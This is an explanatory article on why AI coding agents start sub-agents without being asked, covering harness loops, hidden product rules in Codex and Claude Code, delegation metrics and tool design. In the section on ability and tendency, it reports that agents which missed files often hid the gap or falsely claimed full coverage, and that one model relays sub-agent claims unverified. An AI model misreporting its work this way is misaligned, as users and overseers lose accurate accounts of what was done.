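# What leads AI coding agents to create sub-agents without being told to

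## What counts as creating a sub-agent unprompted

A coding agent is a language model that works on files and runs commands in a loop until it marks a task finished. Many coding agents can also start a second agent, called a sub-agent, which does part of the job in its own conversation and returns the result. By March 2026 the feature was common. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) listed documentation for it from seven products, including OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Cursor. Users can ask for sub-agents, but some agents start them when the user hasn't mentioned them. OpenAI warns that a job with sub-agents consumes more tokens (the word fragments in which providers measure and bill text) because each sub-agent does its own model and tool work. An agent could start sub-agents unprompted because of the task, the tools and terminal it can use, the model, or instructions that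 the user never sees.

### The agent loop

A language model by itself produces only text. The software around it, called the harness, turns some of that text into actions. Codex and Claude Code are both harnesses. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) describes the core of a harness as a loop that takes the user's input and has the model produce either a tool call or a reply. A tool call is a short structured request, such as to read a file or run a command. The harness carries out the request, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again, repeating this until the model replies without a tool call.

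Other text comes before the user's message in that conversation. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) explains how Bui's open-source harness, OpenDev, prepares an agent before the user types anything. OpenDev compiles the system prompt, which holds the standing instructions, and builds a description of every tool the model may call. The model can call the sub-agent tool only because its input includes that tool's description.

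All of this has to fit into the context window, the amount of text a model can handle at once. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* notes that the window covers both input and output, and that an agent making hundreds of tool calls in one turn can exhaust it. Earlier messages and tool calls also go back to the model with each new user message, so a file the agent read an hour ago may still take up room. Context windows generally top out at around 1,000,000 tokens, according to Willison's *Subagents*, and benchmark results are often better below 200,000.

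### One delegation from start to finish

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to check 200 configuration files for plain-text passwords, and each file is about 1,000 tokens long. If the main agent, the one that receives the user's task, read every file itself, it would add about 200,000 tokens to its context window. Instead, it lists the folder and then calls the sub-agent tool four times. Each call contains written instructions, such as to read files 1 to 50, report the file name and line number of every password, and change nothing.

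For each call, the harness opens a new conversation with a model. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, this conversation in Claude Code normally starts without the user's messages or the files that the main agent has read. It does contain a system prompt for the sub-agent and usually the project's instruction files. The main agent itself passes on only the written job, so Anthropic advises including file paths, error messages and earlier decisions in it. If the user had mentioned that one folder holds dummy passwords, and the main agent left this out of the job, the sub-agent would probably report every one of them.

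The sub-agent now runs the same kind of loop as the main agent, reading its 50 files and writing a final message that lists, say, three passwords. According to Anthropic, only this message returns to the main agent; the files and intermediate tool calls stay in the sub-agent's conversation. Schmid (2026), in *How Agents Manage Other Agents*, traces such an exchange message by message. In the simplest version, the main agent waits and receives the report like any other tool result. In another, it continues with other work and is notified when the report arrives. Either way, it merges the four reports and answers the user. At 200 tokens per report, its context has grown by 800 tokens plus the four job descriptions it wrote, whereas reading the files itself would have added 200,000. The total amount of reading is the same, because the sub-agents have read every file between them.

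An agent can divide work without creating a sub-agent, for example by writing a script to search the 200 files or by opening ten files in a single step. An agent with a terminal can also create a sub-agent without using the sub-agent tool, by launching another coding agent from the command line. In June 2025 Willison highlighted this trick from a talk by the developer Armin Ronacher, who had Claude Code run Google's Gemini CLI for side tasks to save Claude Code's own context. The second agent is a sub-agent because it has its own conversation and does part of the task, but a count of calls to the sub-agent tool would not include it.

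### Five conditions, from a ban to an order

Whether a delegation counts as unprompted depends on the agent's instructions. The instructions used in two experiments illustrate the range of possibilities. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) gave agents large sets of files to review and checked whether their final reports were truthful; sub-agents were a side question. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) had agents build whole programs to test whether sub-agents improved the result.

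| Condition | What the agent's instructions contain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | A ban on delegation, or no sub-agent tool at all | Smyth and colleagues: "do not use subagents to carry out portions of the work" |
| Unmentioned | A sub-agent tool, but nothing on whether or when to use it | The main prompts of Smyth and colleagues, as far as the user's message goes |
| Permitted | A sentence that allows delegation and leaves the choice to the agent | Lyu and colleagues: delegate "when useful; you decide how many to start" |
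| Encouraged | A push towards delegation, short of an order | Lyu and colleagues, in their longest runs: use up to 20 sub-agents aggressively |
| Required | An order to delegate | Smyth and colleagues: "use subagents to carry out substantive portions of the work" |

The term "unprompted" fits the second condition most clearly. An agent that delegates under a ban is disobeying, which is a different thing to study, and it has little chance to disobey if the harness has removed the tool. If an agent is ordered to delegate, the fact that it does so is not evidence of its own inclination, although the number of sub-agents and the division of the work still might be. Permission is harder to classify. The sentence Lyu and colleagues used leaves the decision to the main agent, but it opens with the imperative "Delegate", which a model could easily take as a request. Even a more neutral permission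 would suggest delegation to the model just as it starts to plan.

Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* stresses that the user's prompt is only a small part of what the model receives. The system prompt, project files and stored memory make up much of the rest, so a user message that doesn't mention sub-agents does not by itself put an agent in the unmentioned condition. OpenAI's *Subagents* states that Codex should use sub-agents only on an explicit request, so a Codex user who writes nothing about them has in effect forbidden them. This is why Lyu and colleagues needed their sentence. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI v0.142 Delegation Modes and Token Budgets*, reports that a version from June 2026 made this rule one of three settings, alongside a full ban and a "proactive" mode, so the same user message can now fall under different conditions in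 the same product. Claude Code, by contrast, has encouraged sub-agents. When Willison intercepted its traffic in 2025, the description of its sub-agent tool included the advice to "launch multiple agents concurrently whenever possible".

The user's message shows whether the user asked for sub-agents. Determining whether anyone else did requires the model's complete input, including the tool descriptions. That input has to mention sub-agents, because the model needs a description of the tool in order to call it. The cleanest test would use a description that states what the tool does and gives no advice on when to call it.

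### Delegation rate and spawn count

A run is one complete attempt by one agent at one task. The delegation rate is the share of runs in which the main agent starts at least one sub-agent. The spawn count is the number of sub-agents started in a run. The two can come apart badly. Take ten runs, of which one starts 50 sub-agents and nine start none. The delegation rate is 10% and the mean spawn count is 5. Ten runs that start five sub-agents each have the same mean, but a delegation rate of 100%. The arithmetic that connects them is:

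mean spawn count = delegation rate × mean number of sub-agents in the runs that delegated

In the first case this gives 0.10 × 50 = 5, and in the second 1.00 × 5 = 5, so the mean alone can't distinguish an agent that almost never delegates from one that always does. A count of 50 is realistic. Anthropic admitted in 2025, in an account of its research system that Willison quotes, that early versions had started 50 sub-agents for simple queries, though that system was a search product rather than a coding agent.

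Smyth and colleagues ran each model 100 times with prompts that neither required nor prohibited sub-agents. Claude Sonnet 5 delegated in 61% of runs, Claude Fable 5 in 44%, and the open-weight model GLM-5.3 in 74%. A run with one sub-agent counts the same in these rates as a run with twenty. Pooled rates can also hide differences between tasks. Grok 4.6 delegated in five runs, all on the same one of the five tasks, so its rate was 5% overall but 25% on that task.

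The spawn count needs a rule for whether to include sub-agents started by other sub-agents. Claude Code sub-agents have been able to start their own since version 2.1.172, so counting only the main agent's calls may miss some. Giving follow-up work to an existing sub-agent should not add to the count, because it starts no new agent.

### Ability and tendency

A model may be good at delegating and still hardly ever do it unprompted. When Smyth and colleagues had models review files with neutral prompts, Claude Opus 5 and the three GPT-5.6 models never started a sub-agent. In a separate experiment, the researchers ordered six models, including these four, to use sub-agents, and the models did so in all 600 runs. Opus 5 reported 69.7% of the defects planted in the files when it had to work alone and 95.7% when it had to delegate. Sonnet 5 reported 27.7% and 53.7%. Both gained 26 points, although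 Sonnet 5 had delegated in 61 of 100 neutral runs and Opus 5 in none.

The zero for Opus 5 may be due to a hidden instruction rather than the model itself. Smyth and colleagues cite a bug report by a user, Elaye Karstadt, who found this instruction in Claude Code 2.1.219, the version they ran: "Do not call the AgentTool unless the user requested it". Karstadt says it applied only to Opus 5. If this one user's report is right, the experiment put Opus 5 in the forbidden condition and Sonnet 5 in a different one, even though both received the same user message. The GPT-5.6 models ran in Codex, which has its own rule against unrequested sub-agents. Each delegation rate therefore describes a model in a particular harness, and we won't know how much of it is due to the model until someone compares models in the same harness with the same hidden instructions.

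Besides calling the tool when told to, an able main agent has to split the work sensibly, write complete instructions for each part and judge the reports that come back. Schmid points out that a model gets no benefit from having several sub-agents if it waits for each one to finish before starting the next. The main agent can fail at judging the reports even when it does the other steps well. Telling agents to delegate raised the share of text they read in the file reviews from 67.0% to 87.3%. But among the reviews that still missed files, the share in which the agent hid the gap or falsely claimed full coverage rose from 80.7% to 93.8%.

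### Why a model might delegate

Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* advises users to consider sub-agents for work that splits into independent parts, for research that would fill the main conversation, and for a second opinion from an agent that has not seen the first one's reasoning. The idea that models start sub-agents for these same reasons is a hypothesis, and each reason leads to a different prediction.

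If agents create sub-agents to work in parallel, delegation should be common on tasks with several independent parts and rare when each step depends on the previous one or all the edits are in one file. Anthropic's rule of thumb for users is to delegate when a task has three or more independent pieces of work.

If agents delegate to keep the main agent's context short, they should delegate more when there is more text to read. They didn't have to delegate to fit the text in, since every task that Smyth and colleagues set fitted into every model's context window, and the smallest took up 3.5% of the smallest window. All five runs in which Grok delegated were on a review of 240 files of mathematical proofs, which together with a few extra files would fill 76% of its window. Grok never delegated on a planning task with 519 documents, which would fill only 27%. This pattern suggests that a crowded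 context triggers delegation and the number of files does not. But five runs on one task are thin evidence, and proofs are also easier to check one by one than a backlog of interdependent work, so the chance to work in parallel might also explain the pattern.

If an agent delegated to get a fresh look at its work, it would do so later in a run, after it had produced something, and the written job would ask for a check. There is some evidence that a fresh start helps. When Lyu and colleagues handed unfinished programs to new sessions with empty conversations, these made faster early progress than a single long session in every comparison. But the researchers imposed those restarts. The benefit could explain an agent's own choice to delegate only if something connected the two, such as training that rewarded delegation when it helped. A model could equally delegate out of a habit from training,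 or because a tool description recommends it, even on tasks where sub-agents bring no gain. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter would need to look at when the first sub-agent starts and what job it receives, as well as how often the agent delegates.

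## Product instructions that forbid, permit or encourage sub-agents

A coding agent that never starts a sub-agent may be following an instruction that its user can't see. OpenAI's Codex includes such an instruction by default, and a user has reported one in Claude Code that applies only to the Opus 5 model. Other settings encourage delegation, which makes a high rate of sub-agent use just as hard to interpret.

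### The changing rule in Codex

Sub-agents in Codex began as an experimental feature that users had to switch on. In that phase Codex would "automatically decide when to spawn a new agent", according to OpenAI's *Multi-agents*. The feature became generally available on 16 March 2026, as Willison noted that day. By 17 June, when a copy of the documentation was saved, OpenAI had reversed the rule: "Codex only spawns subagents when you explicitly ask it to." By 3 September OpenAI had also allowed Codex on a user's own machine to delegate when a skill (a reusable set of instructions for one kind of job) or an AGENTS.md file (a project's standing instructions to coding agents) calls for it.

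OpenAI doesn't give dates or version numbers for these rules, so each may be older than the saved copy. Vaughan roughly matches them to versions, reporting that Codex created sub-agents only when explicitly asked until version 0.142 in June. A researcher who sent Codex the same neutral prompt during the experiment and again in June would have tested the model under opposite rules. Any change in the delegation rate could come from OpenAI's change to the rules, even if the model had stayed the same.

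Under the September wording, Codex could start several sub-agents even if the user's message doesn't mention them, because of instructions in the project folder. For example, an AGENTS.md file there might contain an instruction to use one sub-agent per module.

Codex's default rule seems to work as an instruction to the model, because the model still has the sub-agent tool. Users can remove the tool by turning off a separate setting, `agents.enabled`, which is on by default. In another edition of its documentation, OpenAI writes that Codex "should only use subagents when you explicitly ask", which is worded like an instruction. A model that follows instructions less reliably could therefore break the rule.

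OpenAI's September documentation of sub-agent settings does not include the three-way setting that Vaughan reports, which has a "proactive" mode. The setting may exist under another name or only in some versions, so anyone relying on it should test it in the version they run.

### The permission sentence

Lyu and colleagues lifted the default rule with a permission sentence that begins, "Delegate independent parts of this task to Codex's native subagents when useful". They describe this sentence as the product's documented way to enable sub-agents, citing OpenAI documentation they accessed on 25 September 2026.

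Lyu and colleagues' design also came close to testing the default rule. They averaged three single-agent runs of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, on each of sixteen hard program-building tasks. Two of the three runs had the sub-agent tool but not the permission sentence, and the model started no sub-agents in any of these. They list every run for four of the tasks. On those four, the model started no sub-agents in the eight runs with the tool but without the sentence, and between 7 and 20 in each of the eight runs with the sentence.

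Chance is a poor explanation for that split. On each of the four tasks, two of the four runs delegated, and they were the two with the sentence. There are six ways to pick two runs out of four, so if the sentence made no difference, this would happen one time in six on a single task and one time in 1,296 (6 × 6 × 6 × 6) on all four. The calculation assumes that the runs differed in nothing else that mattered. Lyu and colleagues did not assign the runs at random for this purpose, but all the runs used Codex 0.147.

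So the sentence changes the behaviour, but it is less clear what GPT-5.6 Sol would do if Codex had no rule. The model may be inclined to delegate, with the rule preventing it until the user lifts it. Or it may have no such inclination and treat the sentence as a request. In both cases, it would never delegate without the sentence and would often delegate with it. Finding out which is right would require running the model with the tool available but neither the rule nor the sentence in its input, which is roughly how Codex worked in its experimental phase.

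The opening word "Delegate" makes this harder because it resembles OpenAI's own examples of a direct request, such as "delegate this work in parallel" (translated). A softer sentence, such as "you may use sub-agents if you like", gives permission without making a request, but a model following OpenAI's rule literally might still not delegate. So under Codex's default rule, an experimenter can't easily permit sub-agents without also asking for them. Lyu and colleagues did not try softer wording in Codex.

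Permission may not last through a conversation. Vaughan cites two GitHub issues, 18513 and 18105, as evidence that people whose workflows used many sub-agents had to restate their permission turn after turn. This wouldn't affect a long run with only one user message. In a session with many messages, though, an agent might delegate in the first turn and stop in the fifth because the user no longer mentions sub-agents. A researcher who looked only at the fifth turn could mistake this for a change in the model's inclination to delegate.

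### The reported instruction for Opus 5

The evidence for a similar rule in Claude Code is weaker. Anthropic's digest of Claude Code releases for 20–24 July (2026) confirms that Opus 5 became the default Opus model and requires version 2.1.219 or later. Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.219 Major Updates* (2026), a developer's summary, dates that version to 24 July and lists 27 changes, including a revision of the defaults for how agents run. That description could cover a rule on sub-agents, but it could also cover many other changes.

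Elaye Karstadt's bug report, issue 80988 in Claude Code's public repository, is the only source for the instruction that tells Opus 5, and no other model, not to delegate unless asked. Mercer (2026), in *Claude Code Opus 5 Not Using Subagents?*, dates the report to 24 July and notes that the issue was still open a week later. Mercer, who writes for a company that sells tools for agents, calls the claim "a reported diagnosis, not an official Anthropic statement". Smyth and colleagues are also cautious, writing only that Opus 5 "appears not to call subagents unless explicitly asked to". Both accounts rely on Karstadt's report, so neither independently confirms it.

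The file-review results do fit the report. Opus 5 never delegated in its 100 neutral runs, while the six other models that Smyth and colleagues ran in Claude Code delegated in 44% to 74% of theirs. Those rates rule out a ban that all the models in the harness were given and obeyed. With 0 out of 100, the true rate for Opus 5 under those conditions is probably below 3%. The gap between Opus 5 and the other models looks more like the effect of a rule than of a mild preference. But Grok 4.6 delegated in only 5% of runs in its own harness, so a model can also have a very low rate without a complete ban.

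Opus 5 doesn't run in any version of Claude Code before 2.1.219, so older versions can't be used to test whether it delegates without the reported instruction, which, if Karstadt is right, arrived together with the model. A more practical test would be to give the instruction to Sonnet 5, which often delegated in the file reviews. If Sonnet 5 then stopped delegating entirely, the instruction would be enough to produce the Opus 5 result, though this wouldn't prove that Opus 5 had received it.

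The version number may not determine the instruction either. Mercer warns users against editing Claude Code's cached feature flags, switches that let a developer change a product without releasing a new version. Mercer doesn't establish that a flag controls the Opus 5 instruction, but if one does, two people on version 2.1.219 could receive different system prompts.

Later results don't show whether the instruction was still in place. Lyu and colleagues ran the successor model, Opus 5.5, in version 2.1.283, and it delegated on hard tasks. But their prompts contained the permission sentence, and an instruction with an exception for user requests would probably have allowed those sub-agents anyway.

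Mercer's advice to users relies on that exception. The surest method is to mention a sub-agent by name with an @ sign. According to Anthropic's documentation, as Mercer cites it, this guarantees that the sub-agent runs. For a standing rule, Mercer considers "delegate when useful" too vague, because the model still has to judge whether the user has requested anything. Mercer suggests a replacement that begins "I am requesting the Agent tool for these cases", lists the cases and sets a limit of two sub-agents. A user can put this text in CLAUDE.md, Claude Code's file of project instructions, or have a small script attach it to every message.

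### Settings that push towards delegation

In OpenAI's Ultra mode, the model may start sub-agents unasked when parallel agents would significantly improve speed or quality. In its September documentation, OpenAI describes Ultra as the top of a scale of settings that runs from light to Max. At most levels, users of ChatGPT Work, which runs agents on OpenAI's own servers, have to ask for sub-agents. OpenAI limits Ultra to eligible accounts and supported models.

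Ultra also uses the highest level of reasoning effort, so the model generates more text to work through a problem before it acts. If a model delegated more in Ultra than at a medium setting, the cause might be the permission to delegate, the extra reasoning or both. To separate these causes, an experiment would have to hold the reasoning effort fixed and change only the rule on delegation.

It's also unclear how far Ultra changes the behaviour of Codex. OpenAI describes unrequested delegation in its instructions for ChatGPT Work. For Codex on a user's machine, OpenAI lists Ultra as a reasoning level in the same documentation and repeats that sub-agents need a request or a project instruction. Yet in August, Willison (2026) used GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra in the Codex desktop app and called it "the mode where Sol makes aggressive use of sub-agents". The documentation may have been out of date, or the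 two products may differ in ways that OpenAI hasn't explained.

Willison had the agent build a complete video game from one prompt. It took 52 minutes and would have cost $23.28 at OpenAI's list prices. The session used about 700,000 new input tokens, 148,000 output tokens and 32.5 million cached input tokens, which the provider has already processed and bills at a lower rate. Willison doesn't report how many sub-agents the agent created, so the run shows what a job in this mode can cost but is weak evidence of how readily the model delegates. He had given the same prompt to Claude Fable 5 two days earlier, but in a different harness, so comparing the two runs wouldn't isolate the effect of sub-agents.

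Claude Code reportedly once started about 70 research agents in a single run. The story is unverified, and there is no first-hand account of which model ran, what the user asked for or what the system prompt contained.

Users can unintentionally make later delegation look unprompted by giving an agent a lasting instruction to use sub-agents. On 3 July, Willison told Claude Code to use its judgement to choose a cheaper model for coding tasks and run it in a sub-agent. Claude Code saved the request as a memory file for the project. The file contains an instruction to start a sub-agent whenever a task is mainly writing or editing code, and to keep design and review in the main conversation. If Willison had typed "fix the date parser" a week later, Claude Code could have started a sub-agent even though the message didn't mention one.

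The description of an available sub-agent can have a similar effect. Users of both Claude Code and Codex can define named sub-agents, each with a short description of when to use it. Mercer's example is a code reviewer whose description includes "Use proactively after implementation." According to Mercer, Anthropic recommends specific descriptions because Claude Code considers them along with the user's request when it decides whether to delegate. An agent given ten such descriptions reads ten suggestions to delegate before it reads the task. A test of unprompted delegation should define no custom sub-agents, or define the same ones for every model.

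### Why developers restrict delegation

OpenAI does not directly state a reason for its rule on explicit requests, but its June documentation follows the rule immediately with a warning about token use, which suggests that the reason is cost. OpenAI also advises against letting sub-agents start further sub-agents without a specific need, because a broad instruction to delegate could then multiply through several layers and increase token use, delay and the load on the user's computer. Lyu and colleagues found that, on randomly drawn tasks, runs with sub-agents cost 2.6 to 3.8 times as much as runs without them, for a gain of a few points.

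Agents that edit code at the same time can also create conflicts, so OpenAI recommends starting with jobs that mostly involve reading, such as exploring code or sorting through test failures. Harness developers can't easily predict which kind of job a user will bring, and many users have never thought about sub-agents, so creating them only on request is a cautious default.

Either reason could apply even if the model doesn't create too many sub-agents. OpenAI's ban covers all of Codex, and a company could adopt such a ban simply to make bills predictable. The ban replaced a rule that let the model decide, which suggests that OpenAI disliked something about the earlier arrangement. The problem might have been too many sub-agents, but it could just as easily have been the prospect of offering an expensive feature to every user instead of a few volunteers.

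A ban on sub-agents that applied only to Opus 5 would be more informative, because Anthropic would have singled out that model. Developers do use system prompts to correct the behavior of particular models. Anthropic changed Claude Code's system prompt to make Opus 4.7 less wordy after finding that it wrote more than its predecessor. Anthropic has also seen agents delegate too much in early versions of its research system. By analogy, the reported instruction could mean that Opus 5 delegated too much in testing.

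This reading is somewhat more plausible because the Claude Code team has a reason to avoid such prohibitions. At an event Willison hosted in July, team members said they had cut the system prompt by 80% and that lists of things not to do can make the newest models perform worse. If the same team added a new prohibition that month, it presumably considered the problem serious enough to risk worse performance.

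But the reported instruction might have a reason other than over-delegation. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's admission that Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". A developer might restrict delegation for that reason even if the model delegated no more often than others. Anthropic also made Opus 5 the default on several subscription plans, where frequent use of sub-agents would be expensive across so many users. On those plans it has a context window of a million tokens, so it has less need to hand off reading. Opus 5 reported many more planted defects in the file reviews when it had to use sub-agents, so the reason is very unlikely to be that it gains nothing from them. I still think a tendency to over-delegate is the most likely explanation of the instruction, but it isn't an established fact about the model.

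### What a rate under instructions can reveal

Suppose that a ban never makes a model delegate more, and that permission or an order never makes it delegate less. The rate without any instruction must then lie between the two:

rate under a ban ≤ rate with no instruction ≤ rate under permission or an order

For the models discussed here, these limits are mostly too wide to be useful.

| Model and task | Under a ban | Under permission or an order | Possible rate with no instruction |
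|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, four program-building tasks (Lyu and colleagues) | 0 of 8 runs | 8 of 8 runs, with permission | Anything from 0% to 100% |
| Opus 5 in Claude Code, file reviews (Smyth and colleagues) | 0 of 100 runs, if the reported ban is real | 100 of 100 runs, under an order | Anything from 0% to 100% |
| Grok 4.6 in Claude Code, two program-building tasks (Lyu and colleagues) | Not tested | 0 of 2 runs, with permission | Probably low on these tasks |

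Grok's result is the most informative of the three because the model didn't delegate even when the prompt invited it to. But the result rests on one run per task. A model that delegated in 40% of runs would still have a 36% chance (0.6 × 0.6) of creating no sub-agents in two runs.

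## How coding products let one agent start another

Instructions about delegation matter only if the agent can start a sub-agent. Some coding products have a dedicated tool for starting sub-agents, and others don't. The tool's design could change how often an agent delegates, and an agent with a terminal may not need the tool.

### Sub-agent tools

*Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) compares the source code of 13 open-source harnesses. In five of them (Codex CLI, OpenCode, Gemini CLI, OpenHands and Cline), the main agent can explicitly start a sub-agent. The other eight have no tool for this. One of these, Prometheus, divides its work among nested stages, but its code controls movement between stages, so the model never decides to create an agent.

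Rombaut left out Claude Code because Anthropic doesn't publish its source code. The last row of the table comes from Anthropic's documentation as of late November 2026.

| Harness | How the main agent starts a sub-agent | Notable features |
|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI | Separate tools to start, message, resume, wait for and close a sub-agent | A maximum depth, at which Codex disables these tools |
| OpenCode | One task tool with four roles: build, plan, explore and general | Fixed permissions for each role; "explore" can read files and run commands but by default can't edit |
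| Gemini CLI | A separate loop for each sub-agent | A turn limit and a deadline, with one last turn to report when time runs out |
| OpenHands | A delegation action that creates a second controller | The event history records delegation like any other action |
| Cline | Two tools, `new_task` and `use_subagents` | A simpler design than the suite of tools in Codex |
| Claude Code | One Agent tool with built-in roles and any that the user adds | By default, at most 20 sub-agents at once and three layers of them |

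The first five rows describe versions from early 2026, and some of these products have probably changed since. Rombaut also studied what the code allows and did not measure what the agents do with it. Agents with a more elaborate set of tools don't necessarily delegate more. Codex has five tools for managing sub-agents, but by default it instructs the model not to use them unless the user asks.

Some harnesses start extra agents themselves. In the version of Codex that Rombaut examined, a second model called the Guardian scores the risk of each tool call from 0 to 100 and blocks calls that score above 80. Another agent consolidates memories from past sessions in the background. OpenCode has an agent that summarises long conversations. The main agent didn't choose to create any of these, so they aren't delegations, but a count of every separate model conversation would include them.

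### Names, roles and waiting

Rombaut did not measure how often agents delegate. Smyth and colleagues and Lyu and colleagues did record delegation, but they varied the instructions in the prompt, not the design of the tool, so their results can't show how much the design choices below matter. I treat the effects of these choices as plausible but untested, except for hard limits, which the harness enforces.

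The tool's description is the most likely to matter, because the model reads it before deciding what to do. Anthropic confirms in its documentation that the descriptions of individual sub-agents influence when Claude delegates, but doesn't quantify the effect. Users could measure it by running `claude plugin eval` on two versions of a description. This Claude Code command runs a set of prompts with and without a plugin and scores the results, and Anthropic suggests using it to check how reliably Claude delegates to a plugin's sub-agent.

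The name of a sub-agent tool might also affect when a model calls it. In version 2.1.63, Anthropic renamed Claude Code's tool from Task to Agent. A model might take "Task" to mean any piece of work and "Agent" to mean a helper, but this is a guess. The renaming does affect researchers, because a search for "Agent" calls in transcripts from before the change would find none, even in runs with many sub-agents.

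A list of ready-made roles could lead a model to delegate more often, because it shows which kinds of work the model can hand off and the model doesn't have to design a sub-agent from scratch. Claude Code's built-in Explore role, for example, is for searching or understanding code without changing it, and almost every coding task involves some of that work. A list could also lead the model to delegate less often if no role seemed to fit the job, but OpenCode's "general" role and Claude Code's general-purpose sub-agent make that less likely.

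Roles and descriptions are hard to vary separately. OpenDev, Bui's harness, generates the description of the sub-agent tool from the roles that exist when the agent starts. Adding a role for database work would change what the model reads at the start of every task, including tasks unrelated to databases. Most projects probably rely on the built-in roles. Rombaut cites a study by Galster and colleagues of 2,926 GitHub repositories, in which custom sub-agent configurations were rare.

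Letting the main agent continue while a sub-agent works could make it delegate more or less. It can save time by running several sub-agents at once, but if it needs an answer before its next step, a report that arrives later is less useful than reading the file itself. Codex provides waiting as a separate tool, so the model can choose whether to wait. In Claude Code, sub-agents started from the main conversation run in the background by default. Under the default settings, the main agent can't wait for them in an interactive session on the user's machine, but it can in the non-interactive mode, `claude -p`. Automated experiments would normally use the non-interactive mode, so their delegation rates might differ from those in interactive sessions, even with the same model and prompt.

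Claude Code also has a kind of sub-agent called a fork, which starts with a copy of the whole conversation. The main agent doesn't have to explain the background to a fork, and a fork costs less than a fresh sub-agent when the job needs that background, because the provider has already processed the shared text. Both differences make delegation easier, so forks could plausibly make it more frequent. Forks wouldn't help when the purpose of delegating is to get a fresh look at the work, since they inherit all the earlier reasoning. Claude has been able to start forks on its own by default since version 2.1.232 in interactive terminal sessions, and since version 2.1.302 in other sessions. Smyth and colleagues used version 2.1.219, so their delegation rates for Claude models may not hold for later versions.

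### Limits on depth and number

For part of 2026, Claude Code sub-agents could start their own sub-agents, to a depth of five. Anthropic's *v2.1.172*, the official release notes of 10 June, states that "Sub-agents can now spawn their own sub-agents (up to 5 levels deep)". In its digest for that week, Anthropic said the cap was meant "to prevent runaway concurrent trees". The index of those digests, Anthropic's *What's new* (2026), says the cap applies to "background chains", which might mean that it didn't cover sub-agents the main agent waited for. The release notes don't make this distinction.

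The five-level default lasted about six weeks. Version 2.1.217, released on 21 July, turned nesting off unless the user changed a setting, according to Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.217 Major Updates* (2026). Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.217* (2026) also reports that the release added a setting for depth, but doesn't give its default value. By late November the default was three layers, though Anthropic's documentation doesn't state which version introduced it.

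Depth barely affects the delegation rate, but it can have a huge effect on the spawn count if the researcher includes sub-agents at every layer. If each agent starts *b* sub-agents and there are *d* layers, then:

total sub-agents = b + b² + … + bᵈ

If each agent starts three sub-agents, one layer gives 3, three layers give 3 + 9 + 27 = 39, and five give 363. Real agents are unlikely to branch so evenly, but a change in the default limit alone could make the same model produce very different counts in June and August.

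Smyth and colleagues ran the file reviews in version 2.1.219, two releases after nesting was apparently turned off by default in July. If they kept that default, sub-agents couldn't start their own sub-agents, so counting only the main agent's calls missed none. Lyu and colleagues ran Opus 5.5 in version 2.1.283, for which the default nesting depth isn't clear.

Version 2.1.217 also introduced the limit of 20 sub-agents at once, which Anthropic's *Week 30 · July 20–24, 2026* (2026) confirms. If the main agent tries to start another while 20 are running, the call fails with an error that tells the model not to retry. Tech Dev Notes reports that Claude then does the work itself or asks the user to raise the limit. The main agent can start more once some have finished, and Anthropic sets no limit on the total in a session, so a run could start 60 sub-agents in three batches of 20. If an agent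 made 25 calls at once, only 20 would succeed. The number of attempted calls is the better measure of the model's inclination to create sub-agents, while the cost depends more on how many it actually creates.

Claude Code's `--max-budget-usd` option can also reduce the spawn count. Since the same week in July, it has stopped the main agent from starting sub-agents once the session has spent its budget. An experimenter who caps spending on each run might therefore find fewer sub-agents on long tasks only because the budget ran out. The first delegation usually happens before then, so the cap is more likely to lower the spawn count than the delegation rate.

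In these July releases, days before Opus 5 arrived, Anthropic limited how many sub-agents could run under any model and, according to Classmethod, how deeply they could nest. It also stopped Claude from launching its code-review and deep-research skills on its own, and code review runs as a sub-agent. These changes fit a general effort to control cost, which weakens the case that the reported instruction to Opus 5 not to delegate unless asked was a response to over-delegation by that model. But such an effort doesn't explain why the instruction would apply only to Opus 5, so over-delegation remains a possible reason.

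### A terminal as a second route

Many coding agents can run commands in a shell, the program that interprets what a user types into a terminal. Some coding agents also have a documented mode for running without a person at the keyboard, which a shell command can start. In Claude Code, that command is `claude -p` followed by a prompt. An agent that runs such a command to get part of its task done is delegating, even if its harness has no sub-agent tool.

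Of the eight harnesses without a sub-agent tool, Rombaut lists five that can execute commands: SWE-agent, mini-swe-agent, DARS-Agent, Moatless Tools and Prometheus. The other three, Aider, Agentless and AutoCodeRover, don't give the model a tool for running commands. To start a second coding agent with a command, the first also needs that agent to be installed where the commands run, with an account and a connection to a model. SWE-agent, DARS-Agent and Prometheus run commands inside a container, an isolated environment that may hold little more than the project and its dependencies. Codex CLI restricts network access for the commands it runs. An agent on a developer's own laptop is more likely to find another coding agent ready to use.

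Mini-swe-agent is the simplest case because its only tool is a shell. A harness with a sub-agent tool has to mention sub-agents in the model's input, but mini-swe-agent and the other four harnesses don't have to. If an agent in one of these five started a second agent to share its work, it would have got the idea from its training or from something it found on the machine. That would be the clearest form of unprompted delegation, but probably a rare one, because nothing in the input would mention the possibility.

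### Who asked for the second agent?

In Ronacher's case, Claude Code delegated work to Gemini CLI by running it in a terminal at a person's request. The case doesn't show how often an agent would do this without being asked.

Anthropic's changelog for 3 November provides indirect evidence that Claude Code sessions run inside other sessions. It lists a new setting for self-hosted runners, which are customers' own machines set up to run Claude Code, that determines whether `claude -p` uses the session's ID and transcript when run inside a session. Anthropic would have little reason to add this setting if nobody ran one session inside another. But the entry doesn't show what starts the inner session. A developer's script could start it, a user could request it, or the main agent could decide to start it.

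A researcher would need the transcript to tell these cases apart. For example, a developer building a code-review tool that calls `claude -p` might ask a coding agent to fix a bug in it. The agent runs the tool's tests, which start a second agent. Nobody asked for a sub-agent, but the main agent didn't delegate anything, because running the tests was part of its own job. If the project's instructions require every change to be reviewed with `claude -p`, the main agent does delegate, but because it was told to. A command counts as unprompted delegation only if the main agent chose it without being told to and it hands over part of the task.

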